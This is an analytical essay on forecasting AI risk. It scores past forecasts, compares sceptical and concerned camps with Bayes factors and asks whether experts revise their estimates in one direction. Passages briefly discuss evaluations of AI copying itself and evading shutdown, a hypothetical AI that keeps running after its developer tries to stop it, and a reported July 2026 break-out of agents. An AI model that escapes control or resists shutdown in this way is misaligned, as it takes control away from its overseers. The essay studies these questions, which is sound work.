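| Amodei, 2023: a substantial risk that AI supplies all the missing knowledge by 2025–26 | AI beat most virologists on the VCT by early 2025, but gave novices no clear advantage in a laboratory that summer | About right on knowledge, too early on beginners' practical ability |
| RAND and OpenAI, 2024: no significant effect on planning | AI clearly helped experts to plan by 2026 | Fair for the models tested, too low if readers took it as lasting |
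| Experts and superforecasters, 2025: AI matches the best virologists after 2030 | It did so by April 2025 | Far too low |
| AI Digest, 2025: 30% chance that OpenAI raises its rating to "high" | OpenAI did, as a precaution | Too low about the rating, unknown about the danger |
| Experts and superforecasters, 2025: 27% of novices with AI complete the core tasks | 5.2% | Far too high |

Amodei's forecast is the hardest to score. He gave no probability, and he made it conditional on companies adding no safeguards, but they did add them. The laboratory trial also took place at the start of his window. Nobody has published a comparable result from the end of the window, in mid-2026, so he could have been wrong about novices by a year or by many years.

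In March 2024 Walsh knew of no reported case of biological misuse involving AI, and no attack that AI made possible seems to have come to light since. This hardly helps to choose between the experts' estimates, because it would take about 250 years without a large human-caused epidemic for the evidence to favour an annual risk of 0.3% over one of 1.5% by a factor of 20.

Without outcomes, experts' risk estimates depend on how they interpret the other two kinds of evidence. In the Forecasting Research Institute's first survey, experts said the annual risk would rise from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI matched top virologists on a virology test. AI did match them, yet when the institute later asked a different group about a slightly broader kind of outbreak, the median estimate was again 0.3%. The new respondents may have trusted the virology test less, or people may be bad at predicting how evidence will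 change their minds.

The laboratory result changed their estimates slightly. Of the 65 people who answered again after seeing it, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and 9 raised it, and the median fell to 0.2%. They also said their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a future trial found that 25% of novices succeeded with AI and 5% without. Before they learned the actual result, they had expected about 25% of novices to succeed with the AI models of 2025, and their estimate had been 0.3%.

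## What near-term forecasts can show about the rival camps on AI risk

The laboratory result barely moved biosecurity forecasters' estimates of the risk. Estimates of the risk from AI as a whole are also hard to shift, and the probability given to an AI catastrophe ranges from very low in the sceptical camp to high in the concerned camp. Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't settle the argument, because its absence so far fits both views.

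But people in both camps also have views about the next few years. If those views differ, events should favour one camp, and readers could then trust that camp more about the long run. They would also learn whether high or low estimates of the risk are more likely to be wrong.

### How far apart the camps are

In the XPT, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For catastrophe, which also includes disasters short of extinction, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. Opinions varied within each group.

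In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a follow-up with people it picked because they disagreed about AI risk. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned participants, who were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the world economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. At the start, the median concerned participant put the probability at 25% and the median sceptic put it at 0.1%.

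Part of that gap comes from the extreme definition, since a disaster that a few million people survived might not count. The participants also estimated the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. The medians were still far apart, at 32% for the concerned group and 1% for the sceptics. Many sceptics found their own figures worryingly high. One thought governments should respond to a 1% chance of such a disaster exactly as they would to a 25% one.

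### What the XPT's AI results are worth

A Bayes factor measures how strongly an outcome favours one view over a rival. It is the outcome's probability under the first view divided by its probability under the rival. The XPT's experts gave higher probabilities than its superforecasters to all four of the AI results that had come in by mid-2025. The Bayes factors favouring the experts are about 2.3 for the MATH benchmark, 3.5 for MMLU, 2.2 for QuALITY and 3.7 for Olympiad gold.

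Multiplying the four ratios gives about 65. Someone who started out thinking the two groups equally likely to be right about AI progress would end up with odds of about 65 to 1, or about 98%, that the experts were right.

That confidence is much too high, because multiplying the factors is valid only if the results are independent, and these four were related. If they amounted to a single surprise, the factor would be that of one question, between 2.2 and 3.7, and our reader would be only 69–79% sure. Four questions is also a very small sample, and the Olympiad question could be scored in 2025 only because AI succeeded. Without that question, the combined factor falls from 65 to 17.

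The ratios are probably also too large. They seem to compare the probabilities each group gave to AI doing at least as well as it did, whereas a Bayes factor should compare the probabilities they gave to the exact result. If both groups' beliefs followed bell curves of the same width, the corrected ratios would multiply to about 16, even treating the four questions as independent.

The larger problem is that the factor reflects the experts' better forecasts of benchmark scores, which don't automatically make them better judges of extinction risk. Suppose we count those forecasts as evidence for their views on extinction anyway. A reader who trusted both groups equally would average 3% and 0.38% and put the risk of extinction at about 1.7%. A factor of 65 would raise this to 3.0%, and a factor of 2.2 would raise it to 2.2%. So even on this generous assumption, the choice of factor affects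 the final estimate less than the choice of whose estimates to start with.

There are reasons not to treat the views as a package, since the experts and superforecasters differed in much more than their beliefs about AI. Readers who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Worry about AI is common in that movement. About half of the experts also dropped out of the tournament, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters, so the experts who remained may not have been typical of experts.

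General attitudes to danger may matter too. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and engineered diseases. Nuclear experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' figure of 0.074%. The AI experts' figure for AI was about eight times the superforecasters'. If experts on such different dangers give estimates seven or eight times as high as superforecasters do, much of the gap may come from how the two groups think about extreme events, which AI test scores do not measure.

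A more direct comparison is between the most and least worried participants, whatever their job titles. The XPT report made this comparison and found surprisingly high agreement on 45 shorter-run indicators. When two camps give an event the same probability, the Bayes factor is 1 whether or not the event happens. The answers to many of the XPT's near-term questions therefore couldn't have favored either camp, however surprising they were.

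### Accuracy and beliefs about risk

The Forecasting Research Institute also checked whether forecasters' accuracy was related to their views on long-run risk. It scored participants on the 38 questions that had resolved, divided them into quarters by accuracy, and compared the quarters' risk estimates for 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the risk estimates were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant.

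This result is only weak evidence that forecasting accuracy and beliefs about AI risk are unrelated. The 38 questions covered hydrogen prices and nuclear weapons as well as AI, and there's no obvious reason why people who forecast hydrogen prices well should also forecast AI takeover well. Participants also differed little in skill. The gap between the most and least accurate groups was only 0.18 standard deviations, and a typical individual did no better than a rule that predicted no change. If the true correlation were 0.1, a study of 169 people would find a statistically significant correlation only about a quarter of the time. So nobody can yet use the XPT's scores to choose between the camps.

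One other measure in the XPT favoured the sceptics. The forecasters who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower probabilities to every kind of catastrophe. The institute is testing this skill as an early sign of reliability on questions that won't resolve for decades. But people with unusual opinions often assume others share them, so anyone far from the average would tend to predict others' answers badly, whether or not they were right about the danger.

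Other evidence points the opposite way. A commenter on the announcement noticed that several forecasters with excellent recent records, including the group Samotsvety and the Metaculus community, gave higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. The commenter admitted that these were a few cases they had happened to notice.

The AI Digest's survey allows a similar comparison for 2025. Epoch AI split the respondents by whether they expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 or later. On the benchmark questions, the first group's mean score was −0.014 and the second group's was +0.059. Individual scores ran from about −6 to 2, so the difference is tiny, and a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 39% of the time. The groups differ in their timelines but not necessarily in how much risk they see, and the survey attracted few real sceptics. Still,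 a year of benchmark results did not clearly separate even people who disagree about when AI will outperform humans at everything.

This is partly because people who expect AGI to take a long time don't have to forecast low benchmark scores. Eli Lifland, a co-author of AI 2027, expected AGI around 2031 at the time of the survey. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, has argued that it is decades away. Epoch AI explains that they differ mainly over what benchmark scores mean. Someone like Erdil can expect scores to rise quickly and still think they are weak evidence of when AI could do everybody's job.

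### Capability and danger

The missing link between short-run accuracy and beliefs about risk is easier to understand if we split the probability of catastrophe in two. For any catastrophe that needs a particular capability,

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = P(\text{capability}) \times P(\text{catastrophe} \mid \text{capability})$$

where the last term is the probability of catastrophe if AI does reach the capability.

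Suppose a concerned forecaster gives an 80% chance that AI reaches some capability by 2030 and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it does, for an overall risk of 20%. A sceptic gives 40% and 0.2%, for an overall risk of 0.08%. If AI then reaches the capability, the concerned forecaster made the better forecast, having given that outcome twice the probability the sceptic did. But the concerned forecaster's risk estimate rises to 25%, while the sceptic's rises only to 0.2%. The gap between them grows from 19.9 to 24.8 percentage points, even though both accept the result.

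News that AI has reached a capability can multiply a person's estimate of the risk by at most one divided by the probability they had given that capability. Someone who had thought the capability 40% likely could multiply their estimate by at most 2.5. For such news alone to move a sceptic from 0.1% to 10%, the sceptic must have given the capability at most a 1% chance.

The 2023 project suggests that the real camps differ mostly over how dangerous advanced AI would be. Rosenberg and colleagues asked for the probability that by 2100 AI would exceed people's cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields. The median sceptic gave 90% and the median concerned participant 88%, so the arrival of such AI would barely favour either camp's view (a Bayes factor of almost exactly 1). If that capability is necessary for an existential catastrophe, dividing the final median forecasts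 of catastrophe, 0.12% and 20%, by these probabilities gives the risk if such AI is built. That risk is about 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned, a difference of a factor of about 170.

The sceptics argued that extinction requires many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is very hard, and that people will probably notice the danger and respond. The concerned participants replied that survival also requires many things to go right. They thought that companies have strong reasons to be careless and that nobody knows how to make a much smarter AI safe. The sceptics also started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of humans had often wiped out less intelligent species.

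However, the camps disagree about a later stage of capability. Rosenberg and colleagues asked when AI would have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future. The median answer was 2045 among the concerned participants and 2450 among the sceptics. Their forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The concerned participants gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI that included extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. So some sceptics may mainly doubt that AI will cause such harm this century. News that AI was gaining power quickly, unlike a better score on a mathematics test, could change their views more than the figures of 88% and 90% suggest.

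*Why They Disagree*, a working paper about arguments over AI risk on the Lex Fridman podcast, sorts each side's premises into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Near-term forecasts are good at testing factual premises, such as how capable AI will soon be, but much worse at testing the causal claim that a capable AI would turn against people.

### Disagreement among economists

The same pattern appears in a different debate, over how AI will affect the economy. The economist Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that forecasters agree about the economics but disagree about how fast AI will improve. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in its survey of 69 economists. Each economist gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast economic growth both overall and within each scenario. The researchers measured how much of the total variation in the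 forecasts came from the speed of AI progress and how much from the economics.

For growth in 2030, 16.1% of the variation in forecasts came from economists' disagreement about growth in the same scenario, and only 0.3% came from their disagreement about how likely each scenario was. Almost all the rest came from each economist's own uncertainty.

The economists did disagree about how likely rapid AI progress is, with the middle half putting the probability between 6.7% and 20%. But the median growth forecast was only about one percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the others, so someone who moves from 6.7% to 20% should raise their growth forecast by only about 0.13 points. Within the rapid scenario, the middle half of the growth forecasts ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a range of 1.6 points.

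This doesn't completely refute Cunningham. The scenarios bundled research, coding and robotics together, so two economists who both imagined "rapid progress" may have pictured different capabilities, and the method would count their disagreement about AI as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think this effect was small, because most economists who departed from the scenarios did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots. They also concede that their sample may have missed people with the most extreme expectations. The study is about growth rather than catastrophe, so it supports the decomposition only by analogy.

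### Eight weeks of argument

Rosenberg and colleagues also tested whether the camps disagreed about danger because they hadn't heard each other's arguments. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31. Both groups read background material, argued on an online forum and took part in about 35 moderated video calls, in which they had to summarise each other's views. By the end, each side could describe the other's best arguments fairly well.

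The sceptics' median moved from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned median from 25% to 20%. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4, so events outside the project may have changed more minds than the debate did.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project saw strong evidence against the concerned camp in the fact that the sceptics held to their views. The commenter wrote that an argument that can't persuade clever people with good forecasting records isn't good enough to overcome the general rule that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. The commenter added that the concerned have more to lose by changing their minds, because if they are right they may be among the most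 important people in history.

This is a reasonable argument, but it relies heavily on the superforecasters' records, which mostly concern geopolitical questions that resolved within two years. On AI questions, the XPT's superforecasters did worse than its experts. Another commenter suggested that the concerned camp relies on long arguments because it is predicting something that has never happened, while sceptics can point to history. That explains why the concerned camp argues this way, but it doesn't make the arguments more likely to be right.

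### Questions that would separate the camps

The project's main aim was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change people's estimates for 2100. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for questions and made forecasts on the most promising ones. A question is useful only if the camps give it different probabilities and the answer would change what they think about the risk.

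The table gives the median forecasts for five of the questions. The Bayes factor is the concerned camp's probability divided by the sceptics', so a figure above 1 means the event would be evidence for the concerned camp's view. The last two columns give each camp's estimate of existential catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens and if it doesn't.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned / sceptical probability | Bayes factor if it happens | Concerned estimate, yes / no | Sceptical estimate, yes / no |
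|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, gather resources and evade being switched off | 25% / 1% | 25 | 25% / 22.8% | 1% / 0.1% |
| AI kills large and growing numbers of people in two separate events | 5% / 0.25% | 20 | 17% / 23.4% | 1.3% / 0.1% |
| Developers try to disable a costly AI system after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 6 | 30% / 17.8% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| The US government requires testing of AI systems before deployment | 80% / 10% | 8 | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
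| AI solves novel mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 0.5 | 20% / 23.8% | 0.12% / 0.1% |

The last row is the most striking in hindsight. AI has since solved the Navier–Stokes problem and helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. The sceptics' probability that AI would solve novel problems had been twice the concerned camp's. If anything, the greatest surprise in AI forecasting favours the sceptics on this question, and neither camp thought it would be much evidence about the danger.

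The row on testing laws has the opposite fault. The camps disagreed strongly about whether the United States would pass such a law, so the outcome will show which camp understands politics better, but it would not move either camp's median.

The question about self-copying AI, which named the evaluation group now called METR, reduced disagreement the most. Even so, Rosenberg and colleagues expect its answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point out of 23 for a typical pair. Most of that reduction comes from the case in which evaluators find nothing and the concerned participants lower their estimates a little. The sceptics' estimate would rise tenfold if evaluators found these abilities, but they thought this very unlikely. Someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance to an event that would raise it to 1%, since a 10% chance of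 being at 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

One answer of "no" is weak evidence. It has a probability of 75% on the concerned view and 99% on the sceptical one, which favours the sceptics by a factor of only 1.3. Ten "no" answers to unrelated questions like this one would favour them by a factor of about 16. A long list of specific warning signs could therefore distinguish between the two views even if none of the signs appeared, provided the questions were unrelated. But Rosenberg and colleagues didn't measure how the cruxes depend on one another, and an AI's abilities to copy itself and to avoid shutdown would probably arrive together.

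The camps would also have to agree beforehand on what an answer means. Some concerned participants said that evidence of self-copying would worry them, while others said it would reassure them because it would show that evaluators could catch dangerous abilities in time. One sceptic objected that an AI might have all three abilities only barely. The concerned group's median estimate of the risk if the killings in the table happened was 17% after about an hour's thought. On a similar question that participants answered in about ten minutes, it was 37%. Medians of eleven people can vary a lot, but an event that can move the same group's estimate in either direction won't do much to settle the disagreement.

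The choice of judge matters just as much. For each camp, the most informative question was whether its own people would change their minds. For the sceptics these were superforecasters, and for the concerned camp they were five named alignment researchers, including Paul Christiano and Neel Nanda. If at least three of the five halved their estimates, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%, but the median sceptic's wouldn't change. Another question asked whether there would be a solution to alignment in principle, as judged by a panel the concerned team chose. A "yes" would lower the concerned median to 2% and leave the sceptics' median unchanged.

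A better question would be about how AI systems and institutions behave, and people from both camps would judge the answer. For example, will an AI system keep running for a week on computers its developer doesn't control, after the developer has tried to stop it? If so, how long will a company or government take to shut it down, and will the next system do the same thing despite the fix? The first part is about whether people will keep control, as sceptics think they will. The rest is about the institutional response, which sceptics expect to work and the concerned expect to fail. Before the answer is known, each participant would write down their estimate for 2100 if it is yes and if it is no.

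The break-out of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 shows why the terms need to be settled first. It was a real failure of control, but the agents hadn't been shown to copy themselves or survive a determined attempt to switch them off. A concerned reader can see it as a step towards the first event in the table. A sceptic can reply that people noticed, the company responded and nobody died. Since neither had said in advance what such an incident would mean, both can leave their estimates unchanged.

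## Whether estimates keep being revised in the same direction

An expert who hasn't said in advance what would change their mind can explain away a single event like the July break-out more easily than a long run of their own revisions. If their estimate of a danger rises every time they revisit it, their earlier estimates were probably too low, and people can notice this without waiting for a catastrophe.

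### Why revisions should be unpredictable

Suppose someone gives a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and expects to say 10% a year from now. They must expect to see evidence that justifies 10%. But if they already know which way the evidence will point, they already have a reason to say 10%, and they should say it now. If $p_t$ is the probability at time $t$, the rule is

$$E[p_{t+1}] = p_t$$

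where $E$ means the average over everything that might happen in between, weighted by how likely the forecaster thinks each possibility is. Someone at 5% can expect to change their mind, perhaps to 8% or to 2% with equal probability, as long as the possible changes average out to zero.

The rule doesn't require rises and falls to be equally common. Suppose the 5% risk is spread evenly over the 74 years to 2100. If next year passes without the disaster, the estimate should fall to about 4.94%, because one year of risk is over. The forecaster is 99.93% sure of making this downward revision, and the 0.07% chance of a jump to 100% balances it. Someone whose estimate of a rare disaster falls slightly every year may therefore be reasoning correctly.

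Expected dates for human-level AI tend to move later as time passes without it. If someone thinks it is equally likely to arrive in each of the next 20 years, their median date is ten years away. After one year without it, the median date moves half a year later. A run of revisions toward earlier dates is therefore a little more surprising than a run toward later ones.

The rule also limits how likely an estimate is to rise by a given amount. A sceptic at 0.1% can't consistently assign more than a 10% chance to news that would take them to 1%, and an estimate of 5% can have at most a 10% chance of ever reaching 50%.

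### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (2019), Augenblick and Rabin test whether people change their minds too much or too little. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as $p(1-p)$, which is largest at 50% and zero when someone is sure. They prove that a rational forecaster's expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty. People who keep changing their minds without becoming surer are probably overreacting to news.

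Movement and uncertainty reduction are equal for any move that starts at 0.5, so comparing them there can't reveal a bias. A move from 0.5 to 0.9, for example, has a movement of $0.4^2 = 0.16$, and uncertainty falls from 0.25 to 0.09, a drop of 0.16 as well. A move from 0.1 to 0.3 has a movement of 0.04, but uncertainty *rises* by 0.12. This is consistent with unbiased updating if other possible outcomes balance it. If the only alternative was a fall to zero, the fall must have been twice as likely as the rise, and movement and uncertainty reduction are then equal on average.

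Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the forecasters' gain in certainty justified.

The test is bad at catching slow drift in one direction, which is the problem in question here. Suppose a forecaster climbs from 5% to 100% in 19 steps of 5 points. The total movement is $19 \times 0.05^2 = 0.0475$, and the initial uncertainty was $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$. The two are equal, so the forecaster passes. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift toward one outcome.

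Their test also doesn't work on dates. We can tell when a probability has moved a lot because it has to stay between 0 and 1, but an expected date has no such limits. Someone who thinks human-level AI could arrive at any time between 2030 and 2300 might reasonably move their expected date by decades after one piece of news. To judge whether the move was too large, we would have to know how uncertain they were. For AI timelines, this leaves the cruder method of counting how many revisions went each way.

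### Dates for human-level AI

In Grace's first survey, in 2016, AI researchers estimated a 50% chance of AI doing every task better and more cheaply than people within about 45 years, or by around 2061. According to Grace and colleagues, that date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. Between those two surveys, the date for automating every occupation moved from 2164 to 2116. The phrase "sooner than we thought" in the 2024 survey's subtitle suggests that estimates moved earlier again.

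| Forecast | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, all tasks, 2016 to 2022 | 2061 | 2060 |
| ESPAI, all tasks, 2022 to 2023 | 2060 | 2047 |
| LEAP experts, AI's impact by 2040 (scale of 1 to 10), 2025 to 2026 | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| LEAP superforecasters, same question | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Kokotajlo, AI replaces a company's software engineers, around January to April 2026 | late 2029 | mid 2028 |
| Kokotajlo, AI replaces its researchers, August to November 2026 | end of 2028 | 2027 |

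Every row in the table shows a shift toward faster or more important AI, but the pattern is weaker than it looks. A one-year change over six years is practically no change, and over the same period the typical date for ESPAI's narrower milestones, such as folding laundry, moved later by three years. Only the 2023 change is large. It came after ChatGPT's release and after AI Impacts had widened its invitations from two conferences to six venues, so part of it could be due to who was asked.

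The direction of the revisions also depends on where the record starts. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, who gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. From that starting point, the forecast dates moved later and then earlier again. The comparison with later surveys is loose, because the respondents were different people and this survey only required a machine to do most jobs as well as a typical person.

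The size of the change is even less certain than its direction. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 answers by combining the questions about tasks and occupations and using the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the mean. This put the date of even odds at 2073, 26 years later than the published 2047 and twice the difference between the 2022 and 2023 rounds. Using one method for every round prevents the method from creating a trend, but the trend could still be 13 years or, based on the question about occupations, 48.

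LEAP avoids the problem of changing membership by comparing the same people. In summer 2025 it asked panelists how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale devised by the forecaster Nate Silver, on which credit cards rank at 7 and electricity at 8. It asked again between April and May 2026, and 264 experts and superforecasters answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the average rose in both groups, but individuals moved in both directions. About 74% moved by no more than a point, 15% (roughly 40 people) rose by more than that, and 11% (roughly 29) fell by more. If people who moved more than a point were equally likely to rise or fall, a split at least that uneven would occur nearly a quarter of the time.

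The superforecasters moved almost twice as far as the experts, and their new average (7.89) is close to the experts' original one (7.86). On this one question, a superforecaster who had adopted the experts' view in 2025 would not have needed to revise it. It would be useful to know whether this happens regularly, because if it does, superforecasters should take the experts' views into account sooner.

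### A forecasting team that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project is a useful comparison because it publishes its revisions and the reasons for them. Its AI 2027 scenario depicted AI taking over coding during 2027. By February 2026, Lifland expected this in the early 2030s and Kokotajlo in 2029. Their median dates had been later than the scenario's from the start. But they also lowered their estimate of how much AI was speeding up research in early 2025, which is a real revision toward slower progress.

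Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) then reversed direction in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!", and moved their dates for automated coding about a year and a half earlier. They had switched to a newer version of METR's time horizon data, added new models, and now thought the time horizon was doubling about every four months rather than every five and a half. Kokotajlo, impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, had also reduced the length of task he thought an AI would need to handle to replace a company's programmers from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again.

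The big revision came in November, after METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI itself accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this implies a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their forecasting model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Everyone on the team now thinks a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, this happens when a company would rather lose all its human researchers than go without AI ones.

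If 4% was the right probability, the forecasters were unlucky rather than at fault, since an outcome that unlikely still happens one time in 25. If it was too low, their model was too confident that progress would be slower. They seem to suspect this, since they discuss several hypotheses for why the model was wrong. We can't tell which explanation is right from one surprise. Counting August, their dates moved earlier three times in a row in 2026, which would happen by chance one time in eight if both directions were equally likely.

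Other people's revisions that month add very little evidence because they were responses to the same METR report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, collected several, including those of Christiano and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030. If METR overestimated the speed-up, these forecasters will all have to move their dates later.

### Estimates of catastrophe have moved less

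AI researchers' estimates of the probability of catastrophe hardly changed while their forecasts of when advanced AI would arrive moved earlier. AI Impacts reports that the median probability of an extremely bad long-run outcome was 5% in both 2016 and 2023. Someone who believed that faster AI was much more dangerous should have raised their estimate.

However, the median can stay the same while many estimates rise. Respondents tend to answer 1%, 5% or 10%, so the median stays at 5% as long as more than half say 5% or more and fewer than half say anything higher. The share saying 10% or more could grow from a tenth to nearly half without changing the median. In 2023 it was already about 38%. The share above a fixed threshold would be a better measure to track from round to round.

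It is also reasonable for risk estimates to move less than predicted arrival dates, because the ESPAI question has no deadline. A researcher who was always sure that advanced AI would come eventually has no reason to raise their risk estimate when they expect it sooner, unless the earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare.

In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's experts for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of people by 2100. The median expert said 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030 and 10% if it progressed rapidly. Ignoring the possibilities in between, someone who holds those estimates and raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 50% should raise the overall risk from 3.6% to 6%, an increase that follows from their earlier answers. If LEAP repeats the question and experts think rapid progress is much more likely but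 give the same overall risk, either something else has reassured them or they are holding their risk estimates down.

Christiano's one-year estimate rose from 4% in September to about 10% in November. Even if both figures describe the same event, a sound forecaster's estimate has up to a 40% chance of rising that far, so the increase is quite compatible with good judgement. The median biosecurity forecaster, however, slightly lowered their forecast of AI-enabled epidemics after the novices' laboratory trial.

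### How many revisions would be persuasive

If upward and downward revisions were equally likely and independent of each other, six in a row in a direction named beforehand would happen by chance one time in 64, and six in a row in either direction one time in 32. Six in a row seems a reasonable minimum for suspecting a bias. If one exception is allowed, about eight of nine revisions would have to go the same way.

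Those figures are only enough to detect a forecaster who almost always revises in the same direction. If a forecaster revised upward 70% of the time, a test of this kind would need nearly forty revisions to have an 80% chance of detecting the lean, or about ten years of quarterly updates.

The AI record contains far fewer than six independent revisions. ESPAI has had three changes between rounds, LEAP has repeated one question once, and the AI Futures Project's dates have moved both ways. The forecasters also react to mostly the same news. ChatGPT, the improvement in coding agents and METR's November report all belong to one technological boom, so counting each forecaster who moved to earlier dates during it is close to counting one event many times. The six concerned participants who lowered their estimates during the eight-week debate weren't independent either, because half of them were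 reacting to the same political news, so the one-in-64 probability doesn't apply to them.

Even a persuasive run of revisions in one direction wouldn't show that experts had been timid. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment, and in data from betting and financial markets, that people overreact to weak evidence and underreact to strong evidence. Suppose strong evidence should raise someone's risk estimate from 10% to 50%, but they raise it only to 30%. Their next revision will be upward on average, even without further news, because they haven't fully accounted for the evidence they already have. Underreacting to strong reassuring evidence would produce a run of downward revisions in the same way.

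The least-drama thesis predicts that experts absorb alarming news slowly and reassuring news quickly. We could test this by comparing how forecasters revise their dates earlier with how they revise them later. At present there is little to compare, because the AI boom has supplied plenty of news that AI is more capable than people thought and not much strong news in the other direction. A long pause in progress would make the comparison possible. If forecasters then took as many steps to move their dates back as they had taken to bring them forward, that would count against the thesis.

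Survey organisers could detect a lean much sooner by asking people to predict their own revisions. When LEAP asks panelists for the probability that human-level AI will exist by 2040, it could also ask what probability they expect to give next year. Anyone whose two answers differ has already broken the rule, and the average difference would show which way the panel is leaning. This would catch only leanings that people are aware of, but those include the leaning of the experts the least-drama thesis describes, who privately expect to be more worried next year but give the lower number now because it sounds more sensible.
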